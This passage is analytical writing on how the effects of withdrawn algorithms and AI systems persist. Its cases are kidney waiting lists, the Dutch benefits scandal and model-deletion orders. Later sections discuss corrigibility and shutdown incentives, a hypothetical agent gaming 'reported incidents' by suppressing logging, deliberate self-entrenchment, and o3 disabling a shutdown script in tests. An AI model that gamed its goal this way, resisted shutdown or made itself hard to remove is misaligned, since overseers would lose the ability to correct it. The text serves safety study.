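Frimpong reports no test of the protocol, and two things in it need changing. It names a responsible officer only at step 9, although somebody has to be in charge from the start. It also does not explicitly require a comparison with people who did not use the system. The review of decision quality in step 6 might catch the caseworkers' cutoffs, but only if the reviewers know roughly what normal decisions look like.

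Frimpong raises a more basic objection himself. An organization that follows the protocol has to produce the evidence "most likely to be used against them", and he has already argued that organizations avoid assigning blame after a failure. A company that honestly documents its failure puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. He therefore doubts that many organizations would adopt the protocol voluntarily. He thinks large customers would have to write it into contracts, or regulators would have to require it.

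He also wants legal protection for organizations that disclose problems in good faith, like the protection aviation gives people who report incidents. Without it, he expects only the organizations with the least to hide to follow the protocol. But this protection could conflict with step 8, since a wrongly refused applicant needs the decision log for an appeal, and that same log embarrasses the benefits office. A reasonable compromise would protect the internal review of what went wrong and leave the logs open to the people they concern.

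### Withdrawing the system from random cases

An office can estimate its persistence share before it removes a system. Suppose the benefits office receives 200 applications a week, and for ten weeks a computer hides the score on a randomly chosen half of them. Because the choice is random, the mix of applicants in the two halves differs only by chance, and a change in the law or the economy affects both equally.

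At the end, caseworkers have approved 50% of the 1,000 files with a score (the "during" figure) and 56% of the 1,000 without one (the "after" figure). For the "never" figure, the office sends copies of another 1,000 randomly chosen files, without scores, to caseworkers in a sister office that never had the program, and they approve 70%. The persistence share is 0.7, as in the first calculation for this office.

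With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the office can be fairly sure that at least half of the effect would outlast the program. With only 100 files in each group, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.3, which is too wide to be much use.

If the office skipped the sister office, it would still learn that hiding the score raises approvals by 6 points, but not whether those 6 points were the program's whole effect or less than a third of it.

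The trial has some weaknesses. Caseworkers still see scores for half their files, which keeps the cutoffs fresh in their minds, so the share might fall after a complete removal. They may also be more careful if they know about the trial, and the sister office's staff may be less careful because their decisions have no consequences. Wang and Baiocchi's design, which removes the algorithm entirely for some people, solves the first problem but needs more staff.

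It therefore makes sense to repeat the comparison with the sister office three months and a year after the removal. By then nobody can update the "during" figure, but the office can still track the gap between its own approvals and the sister office's. In this example, that gap starts at 14 points.

This kind of trial is acceptable only if the system is safe enough to keep using for ten more weeks. If the office already knows that the system wrongly refuses people, it should switch it off for everyone, take the "during" figure from the last few months of logs, and start the comparison afterward.

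### Correcting the kidney waiting list

Organizations have seldom undone the effects of a removed system on a large scale. American kidney care has come closest, though the system removed was an equation, not an AI. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an equation from 1999 raised the result for every Black patient by 21%, on the unsupported theory that Black people have more muscle. A later version raised it by 16%.

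Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their result is 20 or lower. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the race term got 18 × 1.21 = 21.8 under the original equation and did not qualify.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned the race term for transplant listing from July 27, 2022. The ban fixed new test results but left the waiting times already on the list unchanged. Waiting time is one of the main factors that decide who gets a kidney, so the old equation kept affecting transplants after hospitals had stopped using it, even without any human habit to sustain it.

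In December 2022, the OPTN board therefore approved a second rule, which took effect on January 5, 2023. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, every kidney program had until January 3, 2024, to check all the Black candidates on its list, submit corrected waiting times and tell all its patients the outcome. Programs still have to do this for newly listed candidates.

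By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections to their waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait-time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black individuals* (2026). They gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time and a total of 51,061 years. When the rule took effect, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined slowly in parallel. This was a before-and-after study, not a randomized trial, but the rule is the likely cause because other candidates saw no similar jump. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reported that 7,484 of the candidates with corrections received a kidney during the study.

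Fewer than a third of Black candidates received a correction. Some never qualified for one, because doctors discovered their kidney disease only when it had become an emergency and they needed dialysis at once. Others probably qualified but could not prove it. At the Chicago hospital that Obayemi and colleagues studied, staff reviewed 274 Black candidates:

| Outcome | Candidates |
| --- | --- |
| Received a correction | 109 |
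| No qualifying laboratory results in the hospital's records | 104 |
| No longer on the waiting list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 104 candidates without results may have had the right blood tests at a clinic or emergency room whose records the hospital could not see. Some clinics have reportedly destroyed patients' evidence by erasing old results that used the race term, perhaps thinking they were removing a biased number.

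Correction rates also varied between hospitals. Obayemi and colleagues note that two other single-hospital studies found rates of 26% and 54.3%. Jesse Schold, who found a national rate of 32% in the first year, told Glasgow that some centers may have been better at finding old laboratory results or may have had more patients who qualified (*A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, 2026). Patients with better access to health care probably had more old results to find. The rule covers only people on the waiting list, so it doesn't help those whom doctors never referred for a transplant or who died before the correction.

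### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Because the kidney equation was public, anyone with an old blood test could recalculate the result. Dutch officials had a much harder job. According to Frimpong, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to select childcare benefit applications for fraud checks, and the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which it switched off in February 2020. Officials had demanded tens of thousands of euros back from many families.

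Ending the model and the blacklist did not cancel the debts, and rerunning the model would not show what each family was owed. Officials who reassess a case review what happened in each year and hear the parent's account. They check, for instance, whether the authority stopped a benefit without looking at the individual case, or rejected a claim over the slightest irregularity.

By the end of 2025, Dutch officials had recognized 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). About 14,740 of the victims had failed a quick initial check and were recognized only after a full assessment, so the quick check alone would have missed a third of them. Applicants had filed 19,903 objections, of which 8,703 were still open.

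The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, that it had paid more than €1.7 billion in this compensation by the end of 2025. Each victim receives at least €30,000. The government also told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that it had canceled 98% of public debts and paid off 97% of arrears on private debts for parents whose debt problems dated from the scandal.

Many parents also claim further damages, for example for lost income or medical costs. A July letter to parliament reports more than 20,000 such claims, with about 26,000 expected (Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026)). Processing them under the original procedure would have taken another ten to twenty years. The government introduced faster procedures, aiming to finish by the end of 2027. In September, the foundation that handles most of the claims was completing about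 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026)). By October, the government expected to miss the target and estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)). The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion (NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*).

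Missing records could help a Dutch parent, whereas in kidney care a Black patient without an old blood test got no correction. The parent could qualify for compensation partly because the authority couldn't show that it had sent a letter before stopping the benefit. But the rule is generous, and NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 people had received compensation without really being victims.

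State Secretary Sandra Palmen, who runs the recovery operation, called this account incorrect and incomplete. She wrote in the July letter that the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. Settling the matter would mean repeating every assessment. She has refused to do that because it would be impractical and would alarm parents who had been promised certainty, so the number of wrong payments will probably remain unknown.

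The American correction required hospitals to check everyone on their lists, while the Dutch one required parents to come forward by the end of 2023. A benefits office with good logs could follow the American example and search for the people it wronged, which matters most for applicants who never learned that a program had scored them.

The Dutch figures measure redress for old decisions, not whether officials now judge new applications differently. A government could pay every claim in full while its staff kept treating the same families as suspicious.

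### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried another remedy, making companies destroy their models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, face data it had derived without consent, and the face recognition models it had developed from users' photos.

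In December 2023, the FTC announced a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acted on them by following customers, searching them or calling the police. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

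Orders like these cover later models that a company built from the same data, so they deal well with one way a system's behavior survives. They work less well if the company has lost track of those models. It is less clear whether the orders cover a student model that another firm trained on the deleted model's answers.

Deleting the system does not undo what people learned from it. If the alerts taught Rite Aid's guards to suspect certain kinds of customers, the guards could keep following those customers without the software. Deleting a false match also does not clear a customer's name with the police. It can make that harder, because the customer may need a record of the match to show what happened, just as kidney patients needed the old test results. An independent custodian could keep a sealed copy of the logs for such claims while the company destroys everything it could use to rebuild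 the system.

### The case for moral repair

A system can leave behind harm to people as well as records and rules. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Wong and Rieder (2025) return to the A-level grades in Bangladesh and argue that neither withdrawing a harmful system nor reversing its decisions fully addresses the harm. Some students there remained distressed even after the exam board had withdrawn the algorithm's grades.

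Wong and Rieder draw on the philosopher Margaret Walker's idea of *moral repair*. Those responsible, who may include developers and the officials who approved the system, should admit the wrong, apologize, make amends and give assurances that it won't happen again. The aim is to give people grounds to trust that institutions will respect shared moral standards and, where possible, to restore relations between those who did harm and those who suffered it. In the abstract of their full paper, *After Harm* (2025), they call the neglect of people already harmed a "major blind spot" in AI ethics. Xiao and colleagues also conclude, in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), that existing responses fall short of meaningful redress.

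The Dutch operation already includes some of this. A personal case handler listens to each parent, explains what went wrong in each year and, if the parent is a victim, apologizes on behalf of the government. The finance ministry's surveys show that parents value this contact. But the wait for damages is long, so even a sincere apology can leave parents stuck in the government's procedures.

An apology doesn't change how caseworkers decide, so moral repair can't replace finding the cutoffs they still use. But the two are connected, because an office that promises not to repeat a wrong has to know whether it has stopped. If its caseworkers still refuse people with a long gap in employment, the promise is false, even if the managers believe it.

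### What the rules require

Three sets of rules deal directly with the end of an AI system's use or of a technology contract.

| Rules | Who they apply to | What they require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST | Any organization that chooses to follow it | Procedures for phasing systems out safely, and clear responsibility for deactivating systems that do not perform as intended |
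| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as many used for hiring or public benefits | Correcting a system that breaks the rules, or withdrawing, disabling or recalling it, and informing the organizations that use it |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Tested exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions |

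The NIST framework is voluntary, though Frimpong observes that regulated industries treat it as nearly mandatory. Its companion playbook comes closest to addressing residual influence. It suggests that organizations consider which other systems depend on the one they are retiring and preserve material such as its past predictions. It also warns against deleting models indiscriminately, but it doesn't suggest checking whether staff still make decisions the way the system did.

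In the AI Act, *withdrawal* means stopping the supply of a system, while *recall* means getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Under the original Act, these duties would start on August 2, 2026, in areas such as hiring and public benefits, and on August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

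The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, and to limit the risk that a system which keeps learning will learn from its own biased outputs. Both duties relate to how residual influence arises, but they concern systems in use. Organizations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. A benefits office could therefore meet the Act's minimum and still lack most of the logs from a program it had used for three years.

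The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. That right would not help an applicant if, after the system is gone, a caseworker refuses them from memory of how it worked, because the refusal is no longer based on an output.

Under DORA, which has applied since January 17, 2025, a bank must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or the quality of its service, and must have plans for moving its data to another supplier or back in-house. These rules reduce lock-in, but they are designed to protect continuity. If a bank replaces its credit-scoring system with one that refuses the same customers, the exit plan has worked as intended, even if the old refusals were wrong.

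None of these rules specifically covers residual influence. Other laws can still apply to the decisions it produces, since a discriminatory refusal can be illegal whether a program or a caseworker made it. But the applicant has to notice and prove the discrimination, and the office has no duty to look for it. The purchase contract for the system could create that duty by requiring the office to test its caseworkers before they ever see a score and again after the system is gone. These tests would also provide some of the "never" figure that organizations usually lack.

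## What persistence means for shutting down a misaligned AI

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The obvious last resort is to switch it off or go back to an earlier version. This works only if the problem ends when the system stops running.

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent for two years to approve code changes and write security policy. The company wants fewer security incidents, but the agent has learned to aim for fewer *reported* incidents. It favors code that records little, and in the policy it instructs engineers not to log failed logins from inside the company. When an audit exposes this goal, the company withdraws the agent the same day.

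After the company withdraws the agent, the code it approved keeps running and the policy stays in force. Engineers who have learned what the agent tended to approve keep writing code that logs little. Suppose 90% of code changes would include proper logging if the company had never used the agent, 50% did while the agent was in use, and 58% do after the withdrawal. The persistence share is then (58 − 90) / (50 − 90) = 0.8.

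Going back to an earlier version of the agent might not help much. Even if that version had the right goal, it would check new code against the policy that the later version wrote.

### What corrigibility covers

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe a *corrigible* AI as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. When it modifies itself or creates new systems, it preserves people's ability to correct it.

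They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or try to get someone else to press it.
4. It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work.

Nayebi (2026) restates these conditions as a safety target that does not require anyone to specify all human values.

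The conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose an agent values its normal work at 100 and shutdown at 50, and expects a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected value is 75. If it can reduce that chance to 10% by giving up 5 units of value from its work to talk people out of pressing the button, its expected value rises to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5. If it valued shutdown at 150 instead, it would want someone to press the button.

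Soares and colleagues examine a correction that makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent:

value if nobody presses the button = U_N

value if someone presses it = U_S + f

f = expected U_N without a press − expected U_S with a press

U_N is the value of normal work, and U_S is the value of shutting down properly. The agent no longer gains by giving up work to change the chance of a press, but the correction breaks condition 4. In their example, an agent writes the software for construction machinery and can choose whether the machinery will obey a shutdown command. With invented figures:

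| Machinery software | U_N | U_S | f | Value if someone presses the button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the command | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Obeys the command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the command because that software saves 1 unit of work and f cancels the penalty of 1,000. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will make this choice no matter how small the saving or how large the penalty.

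The correction also gives the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown when its reward depends on chance. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. It can raise this average to 10 by building a small arm that presses the button on tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so f compensates the agent for a shutdown as if the coin had landed heads. Soares and colleagues found no method that satisfies all five conditions.

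Suppose the software company's agent met every condition for corrigibility. It would stop on command, and so would any agents it had created. The policy and the engineers' habits would remain, because condition 4 applies only to things that can obey a shutdown command. The rule against manipulation would not prevent this either, since engineers can learn habits from two years of honest comments on their code. A fully corrigible AI can therefore still have a lot of influence after it is shut down.

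Soares and colleagues discuss a closely related problem when they ask what shutdown should mean for an agent that has started constructing a building. Stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but if the agent had to take down everything it had started, parts of the agent would have to stay active for hours or days. The software company faces a similar choice. Its agent is the best source on what it approved, but having it clean up would leave a system with the wrong goal in charge of the repairs, so people should do that work from the logs.

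### Withdrawing a model that customers depend on

The company in the example could withdraw its agent in a day, but a developer with thousands of business customers may hesitate. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do about a dangerous model after release: restrict users, limit how often they can use it, disable features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. These measures work only while the developer controls access, so they are largely useless for models that anyone can download.

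O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products relied on either. Shutting down a widely used model could break customers' software, drive customers to competitors, and, in some industries, lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to permit withdrawal and to require backup arrangements for critical uses.

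A partial restriction can exempt the customers who need the model most. In one invented scenario, a developer restricts use for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. That makes sense there because the danger comes from people misusing the model. If the model itself had the wrong goals, the exemption would keep it running where it could do the most damage.

In another scenario, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same, because going back a version only helps if the earlier model doesn't have the same defect.

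Customers can reverse a model's withdrawal, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to promote GPT-5, then restored it after complaints, even though it was notorious for flattering its users. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to software developers.

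Just before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This suggests that most people's dependence faded within six months of the first removal in August. However, OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so the share among people who could choose it may have been higher. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The August removal was also not a safety measure, and OpenAI might have resisted the complaints if it had considered the model dangerous.

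A model that nobody uses yet is much easier to stop. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI gave up or postponed some revenue, but no customer had to rebuild anything. By contrast, the Defense Department needed about seven months to remove Claude.

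### Pressures that outlast any one system

Shutting down a system may also change little if other people or systems take over its role. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It also makes little difference who leads. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member.

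Critch tells several versions of a story in which companies automate to keep up with competitors and end up trading mainly with each other. Companies automate management first in one version and begin with software that writes code in another, but the result is the same because companies that automate outcompete those that don't. In a third version, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but so many others depend on the companies to survive that a shutdown would mean civil war. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not be enough.

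These stories are thought experiments that explain how a shutdown could fail, but they do not show that failure is likely. They also do not fully explain why companies would keep expanding at the expense of their own shareholders. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) partly explain this by arguing that a company that insists on close human oversight may lose out to competitors that do not.

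Competition could affect the software company too. If its rivals release products faster because they log very little, the company may replace the withdrawn agent with another that also allows very little logging. This choice is not residual influence if the company would have made it anyway. Suppose competition alone would have reduced proper logging from 90% to 60%. With the other figures unchanged, the persistence share is (58 − 60) / (50 − 60) = 0.2, so rewriting the old policy would achieve little, and an industry-wide logging requirement would do more.

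Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar argument to entire societies. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A state that depends on workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep their support. If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, even if every AI does what its owner wants.

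They call the result *gradual disempowerment*. It can begin before AI replaces anyone, because employers and workers invest less in skills they expect AI to take over. Companies that profit from automation can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. In the software company, engineers can insist on better logging as long as managers need them to check code, but they lose most of that leverage if the company no longer needs them.

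*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still do part of it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He also objects that they treat people as passive, though English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America fought for rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

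This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment will proceed smoothly, but it is less reassuring about shutdown. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breaking had little lasting direct effect and expects that workers and companies that depend on AI may form a powerful bloc to defend it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone does not have to lead to this. The software company is dependent but can recover with enough work. If the agent approved 40,000 changes and each engineer can recheck 20 a day, ten engineers would need 200 working days to recheck them all.

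### Making itself hard to remove on purpose

Suppose the agent's policy also requires the agent's approval for emergency repairs. The entrenchment is accidental if a manager asked for this rule, or if the agent proposed it because its reviews were fast and accurate. It is deliberate if the agent added the rule to make itself hard to remove. The rule has the same wording and effect in each case.

There are theoretical reasons to expect deliberate entrenchment. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so by default it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that it can be rational for a single agent to weaken human control even without competitors or a misaligned final goal. If this is right, checking that an AI has a good final goal would not rule out entrenchment. But the paper derives this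 behavior from assumptions about an agent, not from observations of a real one.

O'Brien and colleagues report that when evaluators tested whether GPT-4 and an early Claude model could copy themselves to other computers, neither could, though both completed many of the steps. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. This is evidence that a model can resist removal in an artificial setting, but not that a model has deliberately made an organization dependent on it over months or years, which would require more planning and be harder to notice.

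A company could test directly for such planning by having the agent draft the same security policy 200 times and telling it in half of the instructions that it will be replaced next month. If the agent makes its own approval mandatory in 30 of those 100 drafts but in only 5 of the other 100, the prospect of removal is clearly affecting what it writes. A negative result would be less informative, because a capable agent might recognize the test.

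If the entrenchment was accidental, the agent's own notes are a useful guide to what it changed. If it was deliberate, the company can't trust those notes, and should first check the accounts, permissions and exceptions that could let another copy of the agent back in. The agent in the construction example fits neither description, because it leaves machinery that ignores shutdown commands only because preventing this would take slightly more work.

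### A leftover rule cannot plan

A running agent can react when people try to correct it. If the company's engineers restored the missing logs, the agent could reject their changes or rewrite the policy. Once the agent is no longer running, the policy stays deleted if someone deletes it, so a persistence share of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the danger remains. The company was right to withdraw the agent first and deal with the policy later, unless a sudden stop would have endangered someone.

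But other people can adapt a leftover rule or take advantage of it. An engineer who believes internal logins are not worth recording may apply that belief to new software the agent never saw. An intruder who finds that the company does not record these logins can exploit the gap, whether or not the agent still exists. The agent may also have left programs that act on their own, which condition 4 addresses.

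### Good behavior lasts too

The agent probably did useful work as well. Suppose it taught engineers to check that data from users is safe before a program processes it. Without the agent, 60% of code changes would include such checks, compared with 90% while it was in use and 85% after its withdrawal. The persistence share is (85 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.83, slightly higher than for logging. This persistence benefits the company, and deleting everything the agent wrote would undo it.

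The agent's useful work also makes the harmful part harder to find, because two years of good advice on safety checks gave engineers a reason to trust it about logging. Safety checks prevent incidents, so an agent whose goal is fewer reports will recommend them just as a well-aligned agent would. That goal conflicts with a well-aligned agent's where a company can reduce reports without reducing incidents, such as in logging, alerts and the rules for what counts as an incident. The company should examine those areas first.

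Persistence can even make correction easier. Critch notes that some processes that survive changes in who takes part are beneficial, including many in organizations with unusually good safety records. If the company has engineers recheck a random sample of every AI reviewer's approvals, that routine could outlast the reviewer and the engineers who started it.

### Replacing the model often

A company that changes models every few months may not give any of them time to become entrenched. Its engineers have less time to learn any one model's preferences, and the company gets regular practice at switching. The decline in GPT-4o's use fits this argument, though choosing another chatbot is much easier than replacing a model that wrote a security policy.

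Frequent replacement can also hide the problem. Suppose the software company used four models in two years instead of one agent. The first reduced proper logging from 90% to 50%, and each later model learned from its predecessor's approvals and kept the figure at 50%. Each time the company compared a new model with the one it replaced, it found no difference. The fourth model appears to have had no effect, and going back to the third would change nothing. The 40-point drop shows up only in a comparison with a company that never used any of the four.

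Changing suppliers weakens this link but does not always break it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues describe how users' conversations with it spread through social media and news stories into the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 readily behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, so the personality had passed between companies, though the harm was small. Jedlička likewise expects early choices about training data and rules to leave "foundational imprints" that may pass to successor systems. Subliminal learning could also pass on less visible traits, mainly between models that share a base.

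The software company can protect itself by keeping a set of code changes that its engineers judged before the company used any AI reviewer, and by testing every new model on that set.
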